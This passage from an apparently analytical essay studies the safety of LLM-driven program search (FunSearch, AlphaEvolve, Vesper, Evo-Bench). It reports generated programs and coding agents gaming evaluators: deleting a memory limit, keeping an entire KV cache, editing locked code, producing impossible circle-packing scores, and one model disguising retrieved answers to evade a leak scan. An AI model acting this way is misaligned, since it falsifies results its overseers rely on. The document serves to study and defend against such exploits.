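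The factor of 100 is an illustration, and the true factor could be much larger. Suppose a harmful function needs three unusual features, each of which appears independently in one draw out of a thousand. A single draw has all three with probability 10⁻⁹, so a million draws from a fixed prompt will probably not produce it. But if each feature raises the score, the database keeps a function that has one of them, later prompts include that function, and the generator copies the feature while varying the rest. If it copies reliably, each new feature takes about a thousand draws or fewer, and the complete function appears within a few thousand. The bound holds for any evaluator when there is no feedback, but feedback lets the evaluator's choices determine which unlikely outputs become likely.

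FunSearch needs this effect to make discoveries. In one comparison, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed the feedback and drew every candidate from the user's original prompt, the case the simple bound covers. The task was to find an admissible set of 3,003 vectors. Two of the five runs of the full system found one, and none of the five runs without feedback did. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) gives the FunSearch team's figures for the best run on this task. The starting function fell 1,161 vectors short. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548 calls, and zero after about 1.7 million. An operator who gave up feedback would keep the simple bound but lose much of the system's ability to make discoveries.

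The bound is also useless for a model that often produces harmful output. If one draw in a thousand is harmful, Nq is 1,000 for a million draws, but a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is useful only when q is far below 1/N, which is hard to establish by testing. A test of M draws with no harmful output supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that q is below about 3/M. Showing that q is below 10⁻⁹ would take three billion clean draws, 3,000 times as many as the search itself. By the supplement's estimate, two million draws with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, would cost $800 to $1,400 including evaluation. At that rate the test would cost $1.2 million to $2.1 million, and somebody would still need a way to recognise a harmful function on sight. In practice, a tiny q is an assumption, which is fairly reasonable for Codey completing short arithmetic functions but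 less so as candidates grow longer and prompts more varied.

### How much of the credit belongs to the model

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed FunSearch a few weeks after it appeared and thought the excitement about it was unwarranted. He described it as a genetic programming algorithm, a much older kind of method that makes small changes to programs and keeps the ones that work best, with the language model as a subroutine that supplies the changes. He concluded that the results indicate nothing about the model's knowledge of mathematics or its ability to reason. He thought the discovery of the symmetry was the most interesting part of the project, and gave 99.99% of the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team.

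The example prompt in the FunSearch paper has the title "Finds large cap sets" and describes the function as ranking elements to add to the cap set, so Davis's premise that nobody ever tells the model what problem it is working on is too strong. He is right that the prompt omits the skeleton and the evaluate function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues agree with much of his reading, since they also describe the model as making little use of the problem's context.

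To test how much the model contributed, the researchers replaced it with a program that made random changes to the code, using a hand-tuned list of operations, and left the rest of FunSearch alone. On the 3,003-vector task, this version was still at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs. The researchers were surprised that it did so well, which suggests that the skeleton and the database account for a good part of the performance. StarCoder did slightly worse than Codey. It never found the full set, but its sets were still large enough to improve on the earlier lower bound for C. A model trained on human code therefore makes much better changes than a random process because it has learned what plausible code looks like, though the evaluator's scores direct the search. The choice between the two models mattered less.

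Davis also asked how many other problems the team had tried, which the paper does not report. Without that number, nobody can tell from four successes how often the method works. He predicted it would remain a niche technique. By December 2024, according to an update that Fawzi and Romera Paredes added to their announcement, the same approach was producing better solutions than top competitors in programming contests where the aim is the best approximate answer. People wrote the main body of each program, and the model evolved the function that steered it. These contests suit FunSearch because a computer can score every attempt. The results show that it works on more problems, but they do not address Davis's doubts about problems that lack such a score.

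Davis's review matters for safety because of a thought experiment. Davis argued that if an AI of superhuman mathematical ability replaced Codey, it would have no opportunity to use that ability, because it would not know that its work involved a cap set and a greedy algorithm. If he were right, the design would keep the generator from knowing what problem it was working on, and a much stronger model could do little more within that design than a weak one.

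The actual prompt undermines this argument. A model that knew the literature on cap sets could recognise the problem from the title, guess from the word "priority" that a greedy procedure would use its answer, and write a function based on what it knew. The same knowledge would help a model with its own goals work out how people might use its code. The ignorance that Davis described therefore seems to be due more to Codey than to the design. To build that ignorance into the design, an operator would have to remove the title and the description from every prompt, a variant the researchers did not include in their comparisons.

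## AlphaEvolve: wider feedback, larger programs and deployment at Google

FunSearch's generator wrote one short function at a time, and its prompts contained no scores or error messages. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, lifted most of these limits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) calls the system a coding agent, but its models do not choose what happens next. A fixed program picks earlier candidates from a database, builds a prompt, asks a model for a change, runs the changed program and stores the result. The models' output has effects only through execution, feedback and adoption, so AlphaEvolve is still a score-only system, although all three routes are wider than in FunSearch.

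### From one function to a whole file

The user supplies a working program and an evaluate function, and uses comments to mark the code blocks that the generator may change. These blocks can contain hundreds of lines, in any programming language, across a whole file, whereas FunSearch's functions were 10 to 20 lines of Python.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy, the current version with 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. The generator returns a short explanation and a list of edits, each pairing a piece of the current code with its replacement. In this example, the edits add layers to the network and change the training method. AlphaEvolve applies them, trains the new classifier and stores the program with its scores. The generator uses two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produces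 many candidates quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally contributes a better one.

The prompts usually include the scores of earlier programs and the output from running them. The user can add equations, code or whole research papers. The models also write some of the instructions in their own prompts, and AlphaEvolve keeps these in a second database, where they evolve alongside the programs. These instructions are never executed, so they can be tested only through the candidate programs they help produce.

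AlphaEvolve's prompts can explain the problem in full, and Novikov and colleagues found that stronger models gave better results, whereas larger models did not improve FunSearch's results. So Davis's argument that FunSearch's design would hold back even a superhuman model does not apply to AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve also allows longer evaluations than FunSearch, which had to score each candidate within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates where FunSearch used millions, so its users can spend around 100 hours of computing on each one, spread over many machines. To save time, they can run small, easy tests first and run harder ones only on promising candidates.

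Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, and either add its grade to the scores or use it to reject candidates. This reintroduces the risk that text in a candidate, such as a comment praising the code's simplicity, will influence its evaluation.

Execution is also harder to contain. A candidate that trains a neural network needs large code libraries, specialised chips and hours of running time. Peng and colleagues' import check would reject it, so the operator has to rely much more on the sandbox.

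The smaller number of candidates helps with one risk, since the simple bound on harmful output is Nq, where N is the number of draws and q is the chance of harm in a single draw. Cutting N a thousandfold would cut this bound a thousandfold if q stayed the same, but q probably rises. A file of several hundred lines has more room for a harmful passage than a 15-line function, and a prompt full of scores and research papers gives a strong model more information to use.

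The best-known result came from a candidate that was itself a search program. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 49 multiplications of single numbers. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard numerical procedure that looks for methods with fewer multiplications, and let AlphaEvolve rewrite it. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded every entry to a whole or half number, so that a winning method would be exact. In one version, the improvements built up over 15 successive changes, which included random noise and new penalty terms. AlphaEvolve eventually found a method that needs 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

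### What the feedback buys

Novikov and colleagues removed or restricted parts of the system one at a time, with three runs for each setting. In the version without evolution, every prompt contained the same initial program, so no candidate could build on another. Other versions left out the background on the problem, left out the instructions that the models write for themselves, let the generator change only one function, or used only a small model. Each change made the results on matrix multiplication significantly worse. Removing evolution or the background also worsened results on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping.

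These tests show that evolution helps on both tasks, but not which part of the feedback causes the improvement, because removing evolution removes the earlier programs, their scores and their output together.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) reports a comparison less favourable to evolution. It points out that researchers usually compare methods at an equal number of candidates, although some candidates use far more tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's input and output. An evolutionary prompt contains the program under revision and part of the archive, and both grow during the run, so each candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. An independent sample, which the model writes from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000. For the same money, independent sampling gets about six times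 as many attempts.

Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks. They ran each system 40 times on each task, with 200 steps per run, and sampled 8,000 independent programs per task. They then compared the two methods at equal token counts and excluded programs that had exploited the evaluator. In 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than sampling's. In the other three, it was 23% to 28% higher. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged to make the smallest triangle they form as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this task rewards a long series of edits to a good program, while on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good.

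The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours sampling in one respect. It ended at the largest budget their pool of samples could cover, when evolution was still making progress and sampling had nearly stopped improving. The main comparison also used one small model, and a test with a third model showed that the size of the gap depends on the model.

A gap of 5% can also be large in practice. AlphaEvolve's record for packing 26 circles into a square raised the sum of their radii by 0.07%, from 2.6340 to 2.6358. On a similar circle-packing task, the evolutionary systems that Oved and colleagues tested beat sampling by 1% to 4%. A method that falls 1% short will usually miss such a record, though it may be good enough for an everyday engineering problem.

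*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate open-source system, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per problem on each method. The first simple method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. The second, which samples programs independently, did so on four. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, however, none of the three methods exceeded 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the difference cannot be attributed to feedback alone.

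*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) goes further and keeps only the best program. Each round, a frozen model writes 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. The prompt contains the current code but not its latest score. On the circle problem, the method clearly beat independent sampling. It also beat AlphaEvolve's record by a tiny margin after 14 rounds, or about 7,000 draws, in under five hours on eight GPUs. On another of AlphaEvolve's problems, the group tried adding an archive of earlier programs, several programs in one prompt, and the output from running the code. None of these gave a significant gain, and most made the results worse.

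Both groups found that earlier code helped and most of the other information did not. This matters for safety because each kind of feedback is also a channel through which one candidate can influence later ones, like the error text in the runs of Peng and colleagues. If program output adds nothing on a task, an operator can close that channel without hurting performance.

On tasks where independent sampling does nearly as well as search with feedback, the operator can remove feedback and recover the simple bound Nq. For the same money, sampling uses about six times as many draws, so the bound is about six times larger. In the earlier example of a million draws, it would rise from 0.001 to 0.006, still well below the 0.09 with feedback.

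The evidence for cutting feedback comes mostly from small models and short programs. Peng and colleagues got much better packing rules when their agents could run code and read the results, which seems to contradict what Beck and colleagues found about program output. The difference may be that the agents chose what to measure, whereas Beck and colleagues returned whatever the last candidate printed. An operator can settle this for a particular task by running independent sampling first, then trying feedback with the same number of tokens and keeping it only if the results improve enough to justify it.

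Training the generator on the scores is another option, but its benefits are also uncertain. Surina and colleagues reported gains from it, as did Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and *Evolving in Thought Space* describes ThetaEvolve, a system that adds optional training to an evolving database of programs. Novikov and colleagues thought the idea needed more study at AlphaEvolve's scale. Beck and colleagues tried a different training method, which makes random changes to the weights and moves the model toward the changes that score well. It raised the average score but lowered the best score, which is the one that matters for discovery. Yuksekgonul and colleagues still have a slightly better result on the problem where Beck and colleagues tested most of their additions, though they used a much larger model.

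### Winners in use at Google

Google has installed several of AlphaEvolve's winning candidates in its own systems. One is used in Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and then no job can use those processors.

This is bin packing with two quantities. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and let m be the same fraction for memory. The winning rule gives each machine the score

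−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when c = m and to more otherwise, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 16 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = 0.125 and m = 0.5, and scores −4.875. The job goes to the machine with fewer free processors, because on the other one it would leave 14 processors to share 8 gigabytes.

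Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator built on past workloads, starting from Borg's existing rule. They tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then installed it in all its data centres. Measurements there confirmed that it recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources on average. The rule had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind announced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

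Borg first works out which machines are available and able to run the job, and the rule only ranks those. It uses the job's needs and each machine's free capacity to calculate a single number, without any information about whose job it is. A bad rule could waste capacity across the whole fleet, but it could not put a job on a machine that was unable to run it. Google preferred this formula to a neural network trained for the same purpose, partly because people can understand, debug and predict it.

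Novikov and colleagues describe three other uses, which limit the candidate in different ways.

| Winner | What the candidate controls | What limits or checks it | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | The ranking of suitable machines | Borg decides which machines are suitable | 0.7% of fleet resources |
| Tiling rule | How a program splits a large matrix multiplication into pieces | The arithmetic itself stays fixed | That program runs 23% faster, and Gemini's training takes 1% less time |
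| Circuit edit | The design of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Verification that the circuit still works correctly, and a check by its designers | Removal of unnecessary bits |
| Compiler-code edit | Low-level code for an operation that language models use constantly | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then proof by experts for all inputs | That operation runs 32% faster |

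The scheduling and tiling rules are each a small part of a larger system that engineers had already built. This limits the damage a bad rule can do, as long as its code only does arithmetic. A bad tiling rule, for example, slows training but does not change the result of the matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve tested tiling candidates on real TPUs with matrix shapes from actual users, and held out half of the shapes to check that the winner also worked on cases outside the search.

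The circuit and compiler edits have no such slot, because each one rewrites the working part itself. A wrong edit could make a chip or a model compute wrong answers, so the checks have to catch it. Testing on random inputs rejects most bad candidates during the search, but it could miss a mistake that appears only on rare inputs, so human experts confirmed that the final compiler code was correct for every possible input. The circuit edit was modest, and other design software found the same saving independently.

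Larger edits may be harder for people to check. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the system was announced, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes one of its circuit designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into its next generation of TPUs. When a design surprises its reviewers, they have to rely more on automatic verification and less on their own understanding.

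### How a frozen model can affect its successors

The Gemini models in AlphaEvolve do not change during a run, but their output can affect later models when Google adopts it. The tiling rule speeds up the training of new Gemini models, and the circuit edit goes into chips that may train others. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve had become a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs.

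These improvements make training cheaper without changing what a model learns from its data. A 1% saving is small, and Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate. They estimate that each round of improvement takes months, which gives engineers time to decide what to install.

The AlphaEvolve paper also proposes a more direct influence on future models. It describes distillation as a natural next step, in which the next generation of base models would be trained to match what current models achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. This would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. Although every run used a frozen model, distillation would let the results of those runs change the model between runs. If any winning programs exploited flaws in the evaluator, those exploits could then shape a model that Google intends to keep.

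Anyone who describes a discovery system's model as frozen should therefore say over what period. AlphaEvolve's model is frozen during a single run. Between runs, people provide the protection by deciding which candidates to install and what data to train on.

### Sixty-seven problems and the choice of evaluator

In November 2025, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao published a much larger test of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 problems and reports the failures as well as the successes. Davis had asked how many other problems the FunSearch team had tried, and this paper gives that number for AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in some. The team concluded that it is good at finding constructions that combine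 standard ideas, where people had lacked the time to try enough combinations. They doubted that it was the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

They usually used what they called search mode, in which each candidate is a program that searches for a good construction within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best construction so far. One call to the model can therefore start a search through millions of possibilities. In generalizer mode, a candidate must solve the problem for any size, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes at once.

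One problem for generalizer mode concerned Kakeya sets. The points are lists of d digits from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want the smallest one. The evaluator built each candidate's sets for many primes and averaged their sizes as a share of all the points. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction of

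p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. It slightly improved the best earlier result.

The score showed only that a construction worked for the primes tested. To establish that it worked for all primes, the team asked Deep Think, a DeepMind reasoning system, for a proof. In one case they then used another system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

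Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of evaluator strongly affects the system's performance and the quality of its results. Some evaluators draw the search toward trivial solutions and have to be carefully designed to prevent this. A score that changes smoothly often works better than one that moves in steps. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that as many as possible touch one another. A simple count of contacts does not change when two cylinders move closer without touching. The search was faster and more successful when the team used a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

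The search space, which the evaluator defines, can matter more than the search method. AlphaEvolve improved the bound for an uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the evaluator so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the new evaluator, every method they tested, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

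Information in the prompt also made a large difference. The smallest known Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, leave out about q^{3/2} points in a plane of q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. When the team told it that q^{3/2} was possible, it quickly came close and eventually matched that result. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

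Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours on average to set up each mathematical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. The mathematical problems may have been quicker to set up because most already came with a number to improve. Google Cloud, which now sells AlphaEvolve, makes customers responsible for designing their own evaluators.

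Operators who cut feedback for safety may recover some of the lost performance with better evaluators and expert hints in the prompt. A person can inspect an evaluator and a fixed prompt once, before the search begins, whereas feedback changes with every step. But a detailed prompt also tells a capable model more about its task.

Operators may not always need a very capable model. On one problem about functions, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but beat the best published result for a few dollars. However, it could not find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions, and the team expected strong models to matter more on problems that require deeper insight.

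Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in evaluators in several set-ups, for instance where an evaluator checked a condition only at certain points, though it should hold everywhere.

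## Candidates that influence the evaluator, and what changes when the generator is a coding agent

AlphaEvolve did not need a model with tools or a plan to exploit the gaps that Georgiev and colleagues found in their evaluators. Other groups have since reported evaluator exploits from similar searches, and some have replaced the generator with a coding agent, which can open files, run programs and revise its work before submitting it. Comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much an agent adds to the problem.

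### Exploits that needed no agency

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source generate-and-verify systems on ten computer systems research problems. One problem concerned mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that combine many smaller networks called experts and use only a few at a time. Servers make extra copies of the popular experts and spread them over many GPUs. The evaluator measured balance as the average load per GPU divided by the highest load on any one GPU. Four GPUs with loads of 10, 10, 10 and 30 have an average load of 15 and a balance of 0.5. A perfectly even spread gives a balance of 1.

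One program reached a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which left very little to balance. A model served this way would have lost most of its experts. The evaluator computed the balance ratio correctly but had no rule that every expert must have at least one copy, so Cheng and colleagues added one. Work on the same problem also produced a real advance, an algorithm that balances about as well as a leading laboratory's own and is 13 times faster.

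A second case is *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenEvolve to search for programs that decide which tokens to keep when most of the KV cache has to be discarded. The KV cache holds the intermediate results a language model stores for every token it reads, and with a long prompt it can take up more memory than the model itself. The evaluator shrank the cache as the program directed and then tested the model on long documents.

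Two of four 500-step searches reported programs that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, almost matching the 95.7 the model scored without any compression. That looked too good, so the researchers inspected the tokens and found that both programs kept everything. A small edit had removed the step that cut the token list to the allowed length, and the evaluator never checked the length. After the researchers restored the step, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, against 84.6 for the group's best genuine policy.

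The generator was a mid-sized open model, and nothing suggests that it meant to cheat. Dropping the last step of a calculation is an ordinary programming mistake, and the search selected it because it scored well. If half of all 500-step searches produce this mistake, the chance per candidate is about 0.0014, or one in 700, since 1 − (1 − 0.0014)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5. Four searches give only a rough estimate, but it shows that even a rare mistake can be enough when the evaluator has a gap this wide. Once such a program appears, valid programs can hardly displace it, because a program that discards most of the cache will rarely score as well as one that discards none.

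Poudel and colleagues now classify an answer of the wrong length as invalid, whatever its score. An evaluator that is itself a language model is harder to fix this way, because no simple rule covers every text that could mislead it.

### Restricted edits and full rewrites

A program search can ask the generator to rewrite a whole file or, as AlphaEvolve does, to change only a marked part. Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and more subtle. They give two examples but no rates, so this is an experienced team's observation, not a measured effect.

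In one example, the program had to assign AI models to GPUs without exceeding their memory. A full rewrite deleted the memory limit, and the new program assigned models without regard to it. In the other, the generator was supposed to improve only the routes for data sent between cloud providers. Able to edit the whole file, it wrote a program that never delivered some of the data, and the cost appeared to fall by 90%.

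According to Cheng and colleagues, restricted edits would have prevented the generator from changing the memory limit, which they call "correctness by construction". The evaluator would also no longer have to catch every way of breaking the surrounding code. But restricting edits narrows the search. They recommend starting with restricted edits and moving to full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing from the file any code that the generator does not need.

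Marking part of a file as editable does not by itself lock the rest. In a later search of 1,500 steps, Poudel and colleagues marked only the formula that ranks tokens as editable, and they thought the code that selects the top-ranked tokens was locked. At step 1,264, a new program took the lead with a score of 95.6. The generator had rewritten its selection code, which once again returned every token. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits did not reject changes outside them. The search also discarded its best legitimate program, from step 1,073, which had scored about 90.7.

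Cheng and colleagues had also referred to OpenEvolve when describing the protection of restricted edits. The versions may have differed, but an operator who relies on such a lock should test it by submitting an edit that violates it. Poudel and colleagues also advise using a stronger reasoning model as the generator if the budget allows, because they expect it to respect a lock even when nothing enforces it. They did not test this, and results from coding agents give some reason to doubt it.

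### Interference and measurement error

These cases differ in whether better isolation would have prevented them. Let V(c) be the score that candidate c deserves for the real task, E(c) the score that the evaluator gives when it runs as its designers wrote it, and s(c) the score that the search records. The total error is then

s(c) − V(c) = [s(c) − E(c)] + [E(c) − V(c)]

The difference s(c) − E(c) is interference. It is zero unless something changes the evaluator, its data or the fixed code around the candidate. The difference E(c) − V(c) is measurement error, which arises when an intact evaluator measures the wrong thing.

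The program that ignored 97% of the experts produced only measurement error, and it would have scored just as well on a fully isolated computer. Deleting the memory limit was interference, because the limit was part of the evaluation as designed. Storing the limit in a separate process that the candidate could not reach would have prevented this. Rewriting the selection code involved both measurement error and interference, since either an enforced lock or a check on the answer's length would have stopped it.

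Confinement can therefore remove interference, but it does not reduce measurement error. For some problems, removing interference is easy. In AlphaEvolve's problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square, for example, a candidate can return 78 numbers, a position and a radius for each circle, and then stop. A separate process checks that no circle crosses the edge and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then adds the radii, so only those 78 numbers can affect the result. Interference is harder to remove in problems about speed or memory, because the evaluator has to run the candidate inside the system it is measuring.

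An agent could increase both kinds of error. If it can write to the evaluator's files, it can interfere with the evaluation. Even if it can only read them, it can find where E and V differ without trial and error. FunSearch's generator, by comparison, never saw the evaluate function.

### Coding agents that can see the evaluation code

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a coding agent replaces the generator. A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools and runs its loop. Vesper starts from a repository, a version-controlled folder, that contains both the initial algorithm and the evaluation code. Each agent gets its own copy, where it can read any file, run tests and fix its mistakes before submitting an improved program. The separate copies stop agents from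 overwriting one another's work, but protecting the evaluator is a different problem.

Ishibashi and colleagues argue that exploits are an especially serious risk when agents can inspect and change the evaluation code, though they did not compare agents with and without that access. They added a check in which a second agent reads each program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail the check cannot be used as starting points for later ones.

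Vesper was tested on the circle problem, with two runs in each set-up and the same number of tokens for all. Some of the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. For comparison, the same models were run in OpenEvolve, which has the model write each program in a single call, without tools.

| Model and set-up | Programs flagged as exploits, with the check | Highest recorded score, without the check |
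|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex as an agent, with the database | 16.6% | Above 10¹⁰ |
| GPT-5.2-Codex as an agent, no database | About 8% | Above 10¹⁰ |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as an agent, with the database | 0% | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as an agent, no database | 0% | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve | Not tested | 2.541 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in OpenEvolve | Not tested | 2.481 |

A score above ten billion is absurd on its face, and a little geometry shows where the absurd scores begin. The circles do not overlap, so their total area π(r₁² + ... + r₂₆²) is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

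r₁ + ... + r₂₆ ≤ √(26 · (r₁² + ... + r₂₆²)) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any score above 3 must come from an exploit, so when the check was off, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded those scores before reporting their best results.

These runs come closest to a controlled comparison of agents and single calls. The large model produced impossible scores as an agent but none through OpenEvolve, although OpenEvolve tried about 1,500 programs per run and the agents only 450 to 740. The smaller model produced no impossible scores in either set-up. So the combination of a strong model and an agent's freedom seems to matter, at least on this problem.

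The evidence has several weaknesses. Besides tool access, the two harnesses differ in their prompts and in how many tokens they use per program. OpenEvolve ran without the check, so a modest exploit that scored 2.5 would have gone unnoticed. Ishibashi and colleagues also do not explain how the programs reached their enormous scores. An agent might have changed the evaluation code, which would be interference, or it might have found a gap in the code that a single call could also have found with luck, which would be measurement error. We cannot tell from the experiment which of the two the agents increased.

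The rate of flagged programs rose from 8% to 16.6% with the database. This could be chance, since each set-up had two runs, or agents may have learned the evaluator's weaknesses from earlier attempts.

No impossible score survived the check. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check improved the results for the larger model, but their scores do not clearly support this. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the check. With the database, it was 2.63110 with the check and 2.63599 without. The check also used tokens, so the search tried about a quarter fewer programs. Here, discarding scores above 3 at the end worked just as well. Most problems have no such obvious upper limit, and for those a reviewer that reads code could be worth the extra tokens. The reviewer was the smaller of the two models, and the group reports no test of how often it missed an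 exploit or flagged a legitimate program.

These runs also cast doubt on the expectation that stronger models would respect locks, since the stronger model was the one that exploited the evaluator. Both could still be true, because a model might obey a marker in a file and look for gaps elsewhere. But an operator who upgrades the generator should not expect the exploits to stop on their own.

Agents still scored higher, which is a reason to use them and deal with their exploits. The larger model reached 2.636 as an agent and 2.541 in OpenEvolve. When the researchers gave OpenEvolve the same budget as a Vesper run, about $390, and used the general-purpose GPT-5.2 as its model, it tried 4,239 programs and stopped improving at 2.502.

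### Separating the agent from the test

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far separation can go while the agent keeps a great deal of freedom. It tests whether one model, called the evolver, can improve another model's harness. The evolver reads the results of 160 practice tasks, changes the harness and requests a new evaluation, up to 20 times. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main experiments, then does the tasks inside the new harness. The final score comes from 448 other tasks.

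The evolver can see the expected answers to the practice tasks, the scores and a full record of what the second model did. Huang and colleagues consider this access necessary for diagnosing failures, although they acknowledge that it creates many opportunities for cheating. They limit what the evolver can do with the information:

- The evolver can write only to the harness and to a scratch folder.
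- The evaluator's code, the lists of tasks and the count of evaluations stay in fixed software outside the evolver's sandbox.
- The second model receives a copy of the harness that it cannot change, an empty workspace, and the tasks without their answers.
- The 448 final tasks run only after the harness is frozen, and the evolver learns nothing from them.

The harness could still improve under these rules. The starting harness scored 29.7, the best evolver (GPT-5.6 Sol) raised this to 46.3, and a combination of harnesses built by people scored 47.5. Each model had only one run, so small differences between models mean little.

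The separation protects the evaluator's code but doesn't ensure that the score measures what it should. Some tasks require web searches, which may return the benchmark's answers, so Huang and colleagues scanned the retrieved content for known signs of leaked answers and gave zero for any task where they found them. One of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3, got around the scan by disguising what it had retrieved. The group found this in a second audit, in which an AI system read the full records of every run, and recalculated the model's score. The scan had run as written, but it didn't recognise everything it was meant to catch, and a tighter sandbox would not have fixed that.

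### Agents that rewrite agents

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmony Harness*, which studies harnesses for writing secure code, that a test can give a misleading score even when it has not been altered. In their experiments, a program passes the functional test if it does what the task asks, and the security test if it withstands a known attack. The agent that writes the program never sees the attack. The model that edits the harness can change only certain folders with each type of edit, and the system undoes any change outside them.

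In one comparison, Yu and colleagues kept only the edits that reduced security failures. Security rose from 56.7% to 66.7% of tasks, but the share of programs that both worked and withstood the attack stayed at 46.7%. This is possible because the two pass rates only loosely determine how often a program passes both tests. If a share f passes on function and a share s on security, the share that passes both lies between

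max(0, f + s − 1) and min(f, s)

With f = 0.70 and s = 0.667, that is between 36.7% and 66.7%. An extreme harness could make every program refuse every request. The attacks would run correctly and all fail, so the security score would be perfect even though the programs would be useless.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether improvements carried over to new tasks with types of vulnerability that the search had not covered. They compared their system with Meta-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which both rewrite a harness as a single block. The figures below are percentage-point gains in the security score over the original harness on SecRepoBench, a benchmark of real C and C++ projects.

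| System | Gain on the tasks used in the search | Gain on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, rewarded for function only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-Harness, rewarded for security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, rewarded for both | +16.6 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rewarded for both | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 |

Each group had 30 tasks, so 3.3 points is one task and the small differences may be noise. The team that built the winning system also ran the comparison, though it used the original developers' code for the other two systems. The general pattern is clear, and it was similar on a second benchmark, where Harmony Harness kept half of its gain and the others kept a third or less.

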